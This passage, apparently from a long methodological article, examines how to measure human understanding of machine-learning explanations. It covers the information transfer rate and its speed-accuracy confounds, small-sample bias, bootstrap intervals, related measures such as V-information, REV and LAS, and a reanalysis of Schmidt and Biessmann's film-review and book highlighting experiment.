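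Mutual information also doesn't separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the subject. Someone who labelled every film review correctly would agree with the classifier 87% of the time and score about 0.44 bits, even with no knowledge of the classifier.

### The speed-accuracy trade-off

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. According to *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014), Henmon first demonstrated it for choices in 1911, by asking people which of two lines was longer and finding that accuracy varied with response time. Researchers have since found the trade-off in monkeys, bumblebees and house-hunting ants.

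The usual explanation for the tradeoff between speed and accuracy is that the brain gathers noisy evidence until the evidence for one answer reaches a threshold. A higher threshold makes answers slower but more often right, because the noise has more time to average out. The same person can therefore produce many combinations of speed and accuracy without knowing any more or less.

Most experimenters ask people to be both fast and accurate. Heitz points out that these instructions contradict each other, so people have to choose their own compromise. An explanation could shift that compromise. A worker who sees three words highlighted in yellow might decide that skimming the text is enough, and a worker who is paid by the task has a reason to skim.

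Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, give a typical curve for a simple two-choice task, which makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Below 0.2 seconds people are guessing, and after that the share of correct answers is

$$a(t) = 0.5 + 0.475\left(1 - e^{-5(t-0.2)}\right)$$

with $t$ in seconds. Someone who takes 1.5 seconds is right 97% of the time, and the formula for the ITR gives 0.55 bits per second. If the same person hurries and answers in 0.65 seconds, accuracy drops to 92% but the ITR rises to 0.95, its highest value on this curve. So an explanation that only made people less careful could raise their ITR by about 70%. Small shifts near the peak do little harm, since the rate stays between 0.88 and 0.95 for anyone who takes from 0.5 to 0.8 seconds.

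Because the ITR divides bits by time, a person who takes twice as long must convey twice as many bits to get the same ITR. The table shows the agreement a person would need at various speeds to match the ITR of someone who reaches 80% in 8 seconds, again assuming two balanced classes and evenly spread mistakes.

| Average time per answer | Agreement that gives 0.035 bits per second |
| --- | --- |
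| 1 second | 61% |
| 4 seconds | 72% |
| 8 seconds | 80% |
| 16 seconds | 91% |
| 24 seconds | 98% |
| More than 29 seconds | Impossible, even with perfect agreement |

Someone who matches 65% of outputs in one second scores 0.066 bits per second, nearly twice as much as the person with 80%.

This exchange rate is reasonable if the aim is to collect labels cheaply. Suppose seven people each answer in one second and match 65% of the outputs, with unrelated mistakes. They spend seven seconds in total, and their majority vote matches 80% of the outputs, which is as accurate as one person's answer after eight seconds. The rate is much harder to defend as a measure of understanding, because all seven people still barely understand the model after voting. A doctor who needs 30 seconds to predict a diagnostic model's outputs perfectly surely understands it better than someone who matches 61% of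 them at a glance.

### Alternatives to dividing by time

The simplest alternative is to report agreement and time separately. If people are both faster and more accurate with an explanation, a speed-accuracy trade-off alone can't account for it, and we can tell which condition is better without weighing speed against accuracy. If they are slower but more accurate, the reader can decide whether the gain is worth the time. *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* similarly regards a combined score as useful only when the effects on time and errors are in the same direction. Reporting both measures takes no extra effort, so there is no good reason to publish an ITR without them.

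Experimenters can also fix the response time. If everyone has to answer within, say, five seconds, differences in agreement no longer depend much on how careful people choose to be. Testing several deadlines gives the whole curve of accuracy against time. In an experiment that Heitz describes, Heitz and Engle used deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds to compare people with high and low working memory. On the hardest items, both groups were at chance when they answered very fast and seemed equally accurate when they had enough time. In between, their accuracy rose at different rates, which a single average per group would have hidden. Heitz advises choosing deadlines that cover the range of times people take without one, because very short deadlines provoke guessing and very long ones have no effect. The drawback is that each deadline needs its own set of answers.

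A third approach is to fit a model of how people accumulate evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, the most widely used of these, evidence starts midway between two thresholds and drifts towards the correct one at an average speed $v$, with noise $\sigma$. For a replication test, the "correct" answer is the task model's output. If the thresholds are a distance $b$ apart and $t_0$ is the time spent on everything except deciding, such as clicking, then the chance of a correct answer and the average response time are

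$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-vb/\sigma^2}}, \qquad \bar t = t_0 + \frac{b}{2v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{vb}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

A larger $b$ makes people slower but more accurate, so $b$ represents caution, whereas a larger $v$ makes them both faster and more accurate, as a good explanation should. Researchers can use accuracy and the spread of response times to estimate $b$ and $v$ separately, and then compare explanations by $v$ alone.

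In *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models with response time and accuracy*, Stafford, Pirrone and colleagues (2020) simulated experiments with two groups who differed in $v$, with 40 decisions per person. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, an experimenter needed about 55 people per group when comparing estimates of $v$, about 115 when comparing accuracy and about 140 when comparing response times. When the groups differed only in caution, comparing response times produced a false finding in nearly every large experiment, but comparing estimates of $v$ did not. But these simulated decisions took about a second. A worker who spends eight seconds on a film review is mostly reading, and a single process of accumulation probably doesn't describe this well.

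The rate correct score is the most similar to the ITR of the other combined scores psychologists have devised. It divides the share of correct answers by the average time per answer. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin once a second therefore scores 0.5 correct answers per second, higher than the 0.15 of someone who is right 90% of the time but takes six seconds per answer. The ITR avoids this problem because coin tosses carry no information about the model's outputs.

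The balanced integration score expresses accuracy and time each as a number of standard deviations from the average, then subtracts time from accuracy. Researchers disagree about whether it removes the effect of caution. Vandierendonck (2021), in *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present*, found that every combined score in the simulations still changed with caution under realistic models of the trade-off. Liesefeld and Janczyk attribute this result to mistakes in the analysis. In their own simulations, a change in caution alone produced a significant difference in average time in 85% of experiments, but in the balanced integration score in only 6.7%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Vandierendonck also points out that the score's average is zero in every experiment, so it can't be compared across studies as bits per second can. Neither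 paper simulated the ITR.

Vandierendonck advises mixing the conditions at random for each person, so that changes in caution affect all conditions about equally. Schmidt and Biessmann chose at random, for each answer, whether the worker saw no highlights, highlights from LIME or highlights from COVAR. Workers therefore couldn't decide in advance to be more or less cautious in one condition, although they could still speed up when they saw yellow highlights.

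### Bias in small samples

The usual way to estimate mutual information is to put the observed shares into the formula, as in the worked example. This plug-in estimate is too high on average. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, explain that chance fluctuations in a small sample create differences that look like real associations. If someone guesses the model's outputs on 20 reviews by tossing a coin, the four cells will rarely match what independence predicts. Any mismatch raises the estimate above zero, and because the estimate can't fall below zero, these errors don't average out.

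For $r$ possible answers, $s$ possible outputs and $N$ observations, the standard correction is

$$I_{\text{corrected}} = I_{\text{plug-in}} - \frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives this term in natural units, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. With two classes and 20 answers, the term is $1/(40 \times 0.693) = 0.036$ bits, so a plug-in estimate of 0.278 bits should be reduced to 0.242 bits.

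Short response times magnify the bias. Before correction, someone who tosses a coin for 20 reviews at one second each will average about 0.036 bits per second, and the careful reader with a true agreement of 80% in eight seconds will average about 0.039. Their scores would be almost impossible to tell apart. The bias also doesn't cancel out when an experimenter compares two conditions with equal numbers of answers, because dividing the same surplus of bits by a shorter time adds more to the faster condition's rate.

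Estimating the rate with more classes requires far more data. With nine classes, the correction is 0.46 bits for 100 answers and 0.046 bits for 1,000. Timme and Lapish report an informal rule of more than ten observations for each combination of values, or over 40 answers for two classes and over 810 for nine. When some combinations never occur in the data, *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) replaces $(r-1)(s-1)$ with a number adjusted for the empty cells.

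Another option is to shuffle the answers among the items and recompute the mutual information, repeat this many times, and subtract the average from the original estimate. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, a study of brain activity, used 100 shuffles and reported that the method subtracts slightly too much when the true information is high. Shuffling can also test whether the information exceeds chance. In *History biases reveal novel dissociations between perceptual and metacognitive decision-making*, Benwell, Beyer and colleagues (2023) asked 37 people to judge which way striped patches leaned. They applied the standard correction to each person's answers, then compared the result with the top 5% of values from 1,000 shuffles.

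Bias is minor in Schmidt and Biessmann's film-review task. They collected nine answers for each of 1,024 reviews, or roughly 3,000 per condition, so the correction is well under 0.001 bits if all the answers are pooled in one table.

### Pooled or individual rates

A drawback of putting everyone's answers into one table is that it treats the group as a single person. Suppose one person matches 90% of outputs at 6 seconds per answer, another matches 80% at 8 seconds, and both give the same number of answers. The average of their individual ITRs is 0.062 bits per second. Dividing their average bits by their average time gives 0.058, and the pooled table, with 85% agreement, gives 0.056.

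If everyone sees a similar mix of outputs, pooling their answers can lose information but not add any, because it discards who gave each answer. In the extreme case, one person always matches the model and another always picks the opposite. Each scores 1 bit alone, but their pooled answers score zero. The pooled score is arguably better here.

Individual rates describe what a typical person can do, but each is estimated from only a few answers. Averaging them does not remove the bias, as Ince and colleagues point out for recordings from many brain cells. If a hundred people give 20 answers each, their average will be too high by the same 0.036 bits. With at least 40 or so answers per person in each condition and only two classes, it makes sense to correct each person's estimate and then average. Negative corrected values should stay in the average, since replacing them with zero would bring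 back part of the bias. On sites like Mechanical Turk, where many workers may do only a few items, pooling answers across workers is often the only practical choice.

### Very slow answers

A single interruption can distort an ITR badly. If 99 answers take 8 seconds each and the worker leaves the desk for ten minutes during the hundredth, the average response time rises to 13.9 seconds. The ITR falls from 0.035 to 0.020, although the worker's answers are the same.

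A few slow answers would barely change the median time, so it is useful as a check. But if the ITR is calculated with the median, it is no longer total information divided by total time. It is better to set a maximum time before looking at the data, apply it equally to every condition, and remove slower answers from both the table and the average. Slow answers often come from hard items, so removing them may also raise agreement, and the experimenter should report the rate with and without them.

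### Intervals over people and items

An ITR from a small test is very imprecise. If one person matches 16 of 20 outputs, the 95% interval for their true agreement runs from about 56% to 94%. On a balanced test with evenly spread mistakes, that interval corresponds to 0.01 to 0.68 bits per answer. Even with 1,000 independent answers and 80% agreement, the range is about 0.23 to 0.33 bits.

In practice, answers are not independent, because a careful worker is careful on many reviews and a sarcastic review misleads many workers. Schmidt and Biessmann gave no uncertainty intervals for their ITRs, and their significance tests on accuracy and time treat every answer as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

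The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can take both kinds of dependence into account:

1. Draw as many people as took part, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Draw items in the same way.
3. Keep the answers that the chosen people gave to the chosen items, repeating an answer if its person or item came up more than once.
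4. Recompute the table, the average time and the ITR for each condition, and take the difference between conditions.
5. Repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Resampling only people would show how much the result might change with other workers on the same reviews. A claim about film reviews in general requires resampling the reviews as well. Resampling both tends to give intervals that are slightly too wide, which is safer than intervals that are too narrow.

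Resampled tables are noisier than the original, so their mutual information is higher on average. *Understanding confounding effects in linguistic coordination* (2014), a study of whether people in conversation match each other's style, uses this kind of gap to correct the original estimate. With few answers, the gap can also make the whole interval too high. If the average resampled ITR is well above the original value, the test needs more answers before its interval is useful.

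## How the transfer rate compares with other information measures

### Bits per second before machine learning

Psychologists began measuring people in bits per second within a few years of Claude Shannon's 1948 work on information theory. In 1952, W. E. Hick timed people as they chose between varying numbers of alternatives. Each doubling of the number added about the same amount to their reaction time, a pattern now known as Hick's law. For $n$ equally likely alternatives,

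$$t = a + b\log_2 n$$

The constant $a$ covers whatever takes the same time on every trial, such as pressing the key. Picking one of $n$ alternatives takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so people gain information at $1/b$ bits per second. If $b$ is 0.2 seconds per bit, the rate is 5 bits per second whether there are two alternatives or eight. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* calls this counterintuitive, since one might expect the rate to change with difficulty.

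*The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System* (Fitts, 1954) applied the same idea to movement. Sixteen men tapped two metal plates alternately with a stylus, as many times as they could in 15 seconds. For plates of width $W$ with centres a distance $A$ apart, Fitts defined the difficulty of a tap as $\log_2(2A/W)$ bits and divided this by the average time per tap to get a rate. Plates a quarter of an inch wide and 16 inches apart gave 7 bits in 0.731 seconds, or 9.6 bits per second. Plates an inch wide and 4 inches apart gave 3 bits in 0.26 seconds, or 11.5 bits per second. The rate fell to 5.6 bits per second in the easiest condition, but the best rates in all his tasks were around 10 to 12.

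Fitts calculated bits from the layout of the plates rather than from what people did, so missed taps don't reduce the number of bits. This hardly mattered in his experiment, where people missed about 1% of the time, but it would matter a great deal in a replication test.

The closest relative of the ITR is the bit rate for brain-computer interfaces, which let people communicate without using their muscles, for instance by selecting letters through recorded brain activity. Researchers usually associate it with Wolpaw, Birbaumer and colleagues, who reviewed the field in *Brain–Computer Interface Technology* (2000), although *Brain computer interface (BCI) operation optimizing information transfer rates* credits the formula to a 1980 work by Pierce. If the user has $N$ options and the device selects the intended one with probability $P$, each selection conveys

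$$B = \log_2 N - \left[P\log_2\frac{1}{P} + (1-P)\log_2\frac{N-1}{1-P}\right]$$

bits. Dividing by the time per selection gives the rate. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses the formula for a device with ten targets and four seconds per selection, which can reach at most $\log_2 10/4 = 0.83$ bits per second.

This formula is mutual information for the case where every option is equally common and equally easy to select, and mistakes fall evenly on the other options. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* notes that these assumptions greatly reduce the data needed, but can produce odd results when they are false. They are false for the book task. Without highlights, the accuracy of Schmidt and Biessmann's workers ranged from 40% to 87% between categories, and they probably confused some categories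 more than others. They chose the right category for 62% of books and took 8.67 seconds per book on average, which the formula converts to 0.12 bits per second. Using full mutual information, Schmidt and Biessmann reported 0.165 bits per second against the true labels.

### When nobody sends the message

People in these older tests know what they are trying to convey, so a mistake means they failed to convey it. Fitts's participants could see the plate they had to hit, and someone using a brain-computer interface has a letter in mind.

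The film-review workers never saw the classifier's outputs, so they had no such message to send. Their answers match its outputs largely because both depend on the same review, much as two thermometers agree because they are in the same room. Mutual information measures how closely the answers and outputs are related, not whether information passed between them. The yellow highlights can carry information from the classifier to the worker, since both LIME and COVAR use its outputs to choose which words to highlight. But the ITR combines that information with what the worker gets from reading the review.

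The measures also differ in what a maximum score requires. A perfect user of a brain-computer interface gets every available bit, but a worker who follows the instructions and labels every film review correctly gets less than half a bit out of 1. The worker can score higher only by making the same mistakes as the classifier.

Comparing the rates with Fitts's is not useful either. The highest ITR that Schmidt and Biessmann measured, 0.197 bits per second, is about a fiftieth of the rate people achieve in Fitts's plate-tapping task, probably because reading takes so long. Hick's law separates the fixed part of the response time from the time spent choosing, but the ITR divides by the whole response time, so a longer text lowers it even if people understand the model equally well.

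Psychologists have disputed the analogy with a communication channel even for Hick's experiment. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* recounts Laming's objection that Shannon's theorem relies on sophisticated coding, which is impossible when people respond to stimuli one at a time. The objection also applies to people labelling reviews. The ITR is still a valid measure of how much information their answers provide per second, but it doesn't estimate the most they could convey.

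### Removing what the true label explains

Conditional mutual information measures what people's answers reveal about the model's outputs to someone who already knows the true labels. With $X$ for the answers, $Y$ for the outputs and $L$ for the true labels, it is

$$I(X;Y\mid L) = \sum_{l} p(l) \sum_{x,y} p(x,y\mid l)\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid l)}{p(x\mid l)\,p(y\mid l)}$$

The experimenter makes a separate table of answers and outputs for each true label, computes the mutual information in each table, and averages the results, weighting each by the number of items in its table.

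Take the perfect labeller and a classifier that is right on 87% of reviews in each of two equally common classes. The ordinary mutual information is

$$1 + 0.87\log_2 0.87 + 0.13\log_2 0.13 = 0.443 \text{ bits}$$

Among the positive reviews, the classifier outputs "positive" for 87% and "negative" for the rest, but the labeller always answers "positive". Because the labeller's answer never varies, it gives no information about which of these reviews the classifier got wrong, and the mutual information between the labeller's answers and the classifier's outputs is zero. The same is true of the negative reviews, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

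Someone who replicated every output, including the mistakes, would score 1 bit of ordinary mutual information and 0.557 bits of conditional mutual information. The 0.557 bits are the uncertainty about the classifier's outputs that remains once the true labels are known. A worker who matches the true label 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, scores 0.15 bits of ordinary mutual information and zero bits of conditional mutual information.

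A positive score doesn't prove that someone knows anything about the model, because people and the model may find the same inputs hard. Suppose a worker who knows nothing about the classifier correctly labels 90% of the reviews it gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. That worker scores about 0.05 bits. Experimenters therefore still need a baseline without explanations.

Experimenters can condition on the true label after the test, using data from ordinary labelling, whereas they must balance the test by model correctness beforehand. But conditioning needs more data. Splitting the answers by true label multiplies the upward bias of the plug-in estimate by the number of classes. For 1,000 answers and nine classes, the standard correction grows from 0.046 to 0.42 bits. If the model is usually right, the result also depends largely on the few items it gets wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann reported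 one rate against the model's outputs and another against the true labels, but not the three-way counts needed to calculate the conditional version exactly.

### Measuring the information in an explanation

Other researchers have tried to score the explanation instead of the person, but this is difficult with Shannon's definitions. The film-review classifier always gives the same output for the same review, so an observer who has the review and can run the classifier is never uncertain about the output, and no explanation can tell that observer anything new about it. A measure can give an explanation value only if it limits what the observer knows or can work out.

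**Limited knowledge.** Jung and Nardelli (2020), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning*, represent a user's understanding of an input by a summary $U$. It might be the prediction of a simpler model that the user has in mind, or a feature that the user would notice, such as the spacing of the eyes in a photograph of a face. The value of an explanation $E$ is the information it adds about the output $Y$:

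$$I(E;Y\mid U) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(Y,E\mid U)}{p(Y\mid U)\,p(E\mid U)}\right]$$

The best explanation is the allowed one with the highest value. Without a restriction on what is allowed, an explanation could simply state the output. Jung and Nardelli consider a linear model with normally distributed inputs, where an explanation is a list of at most $s$ features. The best list predicts the output with the smallest squared error when combined with the user's summary. If the summary alone leaves an error variance of 4 and the explanation reduces it to 1, the explanation has a value of $\tfrac12\log_2 4 = 1$ bit.

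The method sensibly makes an explanation's value depend on who receives it, so an explanation that repeats what the user already knows scores zero. But no person makes any predictions. The calculation describes an ideal observer who knows how the summary, explanation and output are related and combines them perfectly. The user does provide a summary of each training example, but it is a single number, which captures very little of what a person understands.

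*Explainable Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) uses a similar idea to train the model itself. The aim is a model whose outputs have low conditional entropy $H(Y\mid U)$, so that they rarely surprise the user. For a hate-speech detector, $U$ could be the presence of certain keywords. This is close to simulatability, except that a formula replaces the user.

**Limited ability.** Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of an intercepted message in code. By Shannon's definition, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the original, because unlimited computation could decode it. Their alternative, predictive V-information, specifies a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the observer is able to use. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best of these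 rules:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid E) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[E](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(E\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid E)$$

Here $f[E](Y)$ is the probability that rule $f$ assigns to the actual output after seeing $E$, and $\varnothing$ means seeing nothing. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the result is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only simple rules, decoding the message increases the usable information, which Shannon's theory does not allow. This fits explanations well, because an explanation adds no information beyond what is implicit in the model and the input, but puts that information in a form the recipient can use.

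The observer is nearly always a program, because researchers have to search $\mathcal{V}$ for the best rule. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) applies the measure to machine observers and presents the common scale in bits as the measure's main strength. The paper also gives a version for single items, which can be negative when an observer would have done better to ignore the information.

### Scoring written explanations with a language model

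In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) use V-information to score explanations written in ordinary sentences. They build on *Conditional probing* (2021), which extended V-information to observers who already have some of the information. They are concerned about explanations that merely restate the answer. For example, if the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", such an explanation would be that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator.

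REV uses such a sentence as the baseline $b$. One language model estimates the probability of the answer $y$ from the baseline alone, and another from the baseline together with the explanation $r$. Both are copies of T5 Large, trained on true answers and human-written explanations. The score is

$$\mathrm{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

averaged over the test items, where $g$ is the model that sees the explanation and $g'$ is the one that doesn't. An explanation that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.8 scores 1 bit.

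Chen and colleagues compared REV with the judgements of Mechanical Turk workers on 230 commonsense questions, each with explanations from four sources. REV ranked the sources in the same order as the workers did. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) reversed the order of two sources and also gave high scores to the empty restatements. Because there were only four sources, the matching order is limited evidence that REV agrees with human judgement.

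REV doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. Explanations by GPT-3 and LaMDA, two older language models, scored almost the same on average (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 got 77% of the answers right and LaMDA 59%. REV also depends on its evaluators being imperfect. The baseline sentence contains the answer, so a good enough evaluator would recover it from the baseline, and no explanation could score above zero. This may partly explain why human-written explanations of sentence pairs averaged only 0.08, against 0.79 for one set of commonsense questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to the explanations, many of which follow a template such as "A implies B".

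LAS more directly measures how well the task model can be predicted. It is the gain in correct predictions from seeing an explanation, adjusted for leakage. Hase and colleagues made the predictions with a smaller version of T5 trained on the task model's outputs. During training they randomly hid the input or the explanation, so that this T5 could later predict from either one alone.

The adjustment makes a large difference. When the simulator was given one model's explanations for sentence pairs, it predicted 94% of the outputs, but the LAS score was −16 points. The explanations that didn't give away the output tended to mislead the simulator.

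The researchers also made the predictions themselves on 600 items, and their item-by-item scores had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the program's. Seeing the explanation changed the program's prediction from wrong to right on 159 of those items, but it did the same for the human on only 50 of those 159. On most of the other 109, the explanation made no difference to the human, often because they had already predicted the output from the input alone. The program is therefore a rough guide to which explanations help people, at least for tasks where people have common sense that a small language model lacks.

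### What each measure is for

| Measure | Question | Who or what predicts | Does time count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITR | How much do people's answers reveal about the outputs per second? | People | Yes |
| Conditional mutual information | How much do the answers reveal beyond the true labels? | People | Only if divided by response time |
| Jung and Nardelli's measure | How much does an explanation add to what this user already knows? | An ideal observer with the user's summary | No |
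| V-information | How much can an observer with these abilities get from the explanation? | The best rule in a chosen set | No, though the set can exclude slow calculations |
| REV | Does the explanation support the answer with anything new? | Two trained language models | No |
| LAS | Does the explanation help predict the output without giving it away? | A trained language model, or people | No |

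Only the first two measures show whether people have learned about a model, because the others can be high for an explanation that nobody can follow. Suppose the explanation of a 100-word film review lists every word's contribution to the classifier's total, but not the total itself. The list determines the output, and a program that can add will predict it perfectly, so the explanation provides the full 1 bit of V-information for that program. A person with a pencil could add up the list in several minutes, but in eight seconds could add only a few of the numbers and would then have to guess. Three highlighted words contain less information about the output, but a person can read them at a glance.

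Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018), in *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, encounter the same limit in a mathematical model of a person working with a classifier. The classifier sends the person a message with $k$ possible values, and the person combines it with their own independent observations. With $k=2$, the message is just the predicted class. Larger values of $k$ represent an interpretable model, which conveys more than the predicted class. Varshney and colleagues prove that the pair makes fewer mistakes when $k>2$ than when $k=2$, but the proof requires the person to combine the message and observations optimally. People can process only a limited amount of information, so they don't apply the result to very large $k$.

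In principle, $\mathcal{V}$ could be the set of prediction rules that a person can carry out in eight seconds. Nobody knows how to write that set down, so experimenters have to test people, preferably with more than one time limit. *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory* argues that the information in people's responses should rise with the time available, but more and more slowly, until it reaches its maximum. Explanations may differ in how fast people can use them and in how much information people can eventually get from them. With an eight-second limit, the three highlighted words would probably transfer more information than the list of contributions, but with ten minutes the list would transfer far more.

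## Running a timed comparison of explanation methods

Schmidt and Biessmann's experiment is a good template for a timed test because it is simple and cheap, and they published the accuracy, time and ITR for each condition. Anyone planning a similar test can also learn from its weaknesses.

### Materials and procedure

Workers labelled film reviews and book descriptions. The 1,024 film reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters each, with 128 for every star rating except five and six, so half were negative and half positive. Workers sorted the book descriptions, of which there were about 6,100, into nine categories.

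The task model for books was also a logistic regression, and it was correct about 86% of the time, almost as often as the film model. Both models used a bag of words, so they ignored word order.

The procedure had six steps:

1. Fit the task model to other texts, then record its output for each text in the test.
2. Use LIME and COVAR to pick three words to highlight in each text. Discard any text where more than three words would turn yellow, for instance because a chosen word occurs twice.
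3. Send each text to nine different workers. For each answer, choose at random whether the worker sees no highlights, the LIME highlights or the COVAR highlights.
4. Hide the text behind a start button, and start the timer when the worker clicks it.
5. Record the answer, the time, the condition and the true label.
6. For each condition, compute the ITR against the task model's outputs, then against the true labels.

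Starting the timer when the worker presses a start button excludes any time spent away from the screen before beginning. Fixing the number of highlighted words prevents any method from gaining an advantage by marking more text. Random assignment gives each text about three answers per condition, so no method gets an easier set of texts.

The same worker could see highlights on one text and none on the next, which may exaggerate the benefit of the highlights. A worker used to looking for yellow words may read a plain text less efficiently than one who has never seen a highlight. Testing different people in each condition avoids this problem but requires more people.

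### Results for films and books

| Task | Measure | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | Correct labels | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| | Average time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| | ITR against the model's outputs | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| | ITR against the true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Books | Correct labels | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| | Average time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |
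| | ITR against the model's outputs | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| | ITR against the true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

On film reviews, COVAR and LIME highlights both made workers faster and more accurate, and COVAR helped more on both measures. COVAR was also about 53 times faster to compute, taking 0.014 seconds per text compared with 0.75 for LIME. Workers found negative reviews harder. Without highlights, they labelled 87% of positive reviews correctly but only about 69% of negative ones. COVAR highlights raised these figures to 92% and 77%.

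The effects on books were smaller and less even. In one of the hardest categories, COVAR raised accuracy from 40% to 55% and cut the time from 11.4 to 9.2 seconds. In another category where workers started at 40%, it added only two points. In a third, it raised accuracy from 65% to 69% but increased the time from 8.6 to 9.8 seconds, so workers produced fewer correct labels per minute than without highlights. LIME lowered accuracy in one category, from 85.3% to 83.8%, according to Schmidt and Biessmann's table, although they write that accuracy improved in every category.

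As a check, Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted random words in the book descriptions in a separate experiment. The ITR was 4.5% lower than without highlights, so highlighting alone doesn't help. They didn't repeat the check on film reviews, where the effects were much larger.

### Whether explanations doubled productivity

Schmidt and Biessmann say that explanations "more than doubled productivity in annotation tasks". They base this on the ITR against the true labels for film reviews, which rose by 113% with COVAR, from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second. But most people would probably take productivity to mean the number of correct labels a worker produces in a given time. By that measure, the gain is

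$$\frac{0.845/6.66}{0.780/8.91} = 1.45$$

or 45%. A worker produces 7.6 correct labels per minute with COVAR highlights and 5.3 without.

The gains of 45% and just over 110% include the same increase in speed, but they differ because accuracy affects each measure differently. The average time fell by 25%, so workers labelled 34% more reviews per minute. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, which is only 8% more correct labels per review. The information in each answer rose by 58%, from about 0.25 to 0.40 bits, because mutual information is zero when answers are no better than a coin toss and rises more steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. Multiplying 1.34 by 1.08 gives the 45% gain, and multiplying 1.34 by 1.58 gives the gain of just over 110%.

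Which figure is more useful depends on how the labels are used. A company that buys one label per review and uses it as it is gets 45% more correct labels for its money. A company that wants about 93% of its labels to be right might instead take a majority vote among several workers. If workers' mistakes were unrelated and every review were equally hard, three workers with COVAR highlights would reach 93.6% in 20 seconds of total work, while five without highlights would reach 92.6% in 45 seconds. Productivity really would more than double. But workers who see the same three highlighted words are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

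The claim is also based on the more favourable task and the better method. On film reviews, LIME raised the ITR against the true labels by 68% and the number of correct labels per minute by 30%. On books, COVAR raised these measures by 19% and 14%.

Measuring productivity this way is also odd because the classifier alone labels 87% of film reviews correctly, while workers with COVAR highlights labeled 84.5% correctly. For books, the figures are 86% and 66%. Someone who already has such a classifier would employ people mainly to catch its mistakes, and the number of correct labels per minute doesn't measure how many they catch.

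### What the film and book results say about understanding

Because the workers' task was to give the true label, the highlights could raise agreement with the classifier just by helping them read the reviews. Highlights made by someone who knew nothing about the classifier might have helped as much.

Random highlights don't test this, because they neither help people read nor show what the classifier responds to. A better control would highlight words chosen by a person, or by a second classifier that makes different mistakes. If people match the task model's outputs no better with its own highlights than with the control highlights, they have learned nothing specific to that model from its highlights.

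Some evidence suggests that the highlights did more than help people read. With COVAR, the ITR against the classifier's outputs rose by 260%, much more than the ITR against the true labels. If mistakes were evenly spread, the ITRs imply that agreement with the classifier rose about 14 points, from about 74% to about 88%, while accuracy rose by only 6.5 points. Agreeing with the classifier raises accuracy only on reviews it gets right and lowers it on the rest, so the workers must have repeated more of its mistakes. (Schmidt and Biessmann's trust ratio is based on the same comparison.) So the highlights carried information about the classifier into people's answers, even if the workers learned nothing about it.

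### Earlier tests of tables, trees and rules

Researchers had timed this sort of task before 2019, usually showing participants a whole model rather than a few highlighted words. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues compared several ways of presenting a predictive model. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the output for each, a tree asks one question after another, and rules are separate if-then statements. They measured participants' accuracy, response time and confidence in their answers. The models concerned credit scoring, and according to Lage and colleagues, people were most accurate with tables and also preferred them.

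In the 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, 47 students on a data mining course at Stanford answered questions about a model that predicted which of six diseases a patient had. Some students saw a decision set, made up of if-then rules that each stand alone. The others saw a decision list, where each rule applies only if no earlier rule does. Each student answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether certain symptoms were enough to conclude that a patient had lung cancer, and wrote two descriptions of the typical patient with a given disease.

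| Question type | Measure | Decision set | Decision list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True or false | Correct answers | 97% | 82% |
| | Average time | 28 s | 36 s |
| Written description | Correct answers | 81% | 17% |
| | Average time, correct answers only | 113 s | 397 s |

Students were both faster and more accurate with the decision set, and the differences were very large in the written task. Those using the decision list often forgot that a rule applied only if no earlier rule had. However, the two formats presented different models, each fitted by its own algorithm, and the decision list had no rule for two rare blood cancers. The experiment shows that one model was easier to use than the other, but it does not establish that decision sets are easier to use than decision lists in general. The students also had the rules in front of them, so the test measured how well they could read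 a model without having to remember or infer anything about it.

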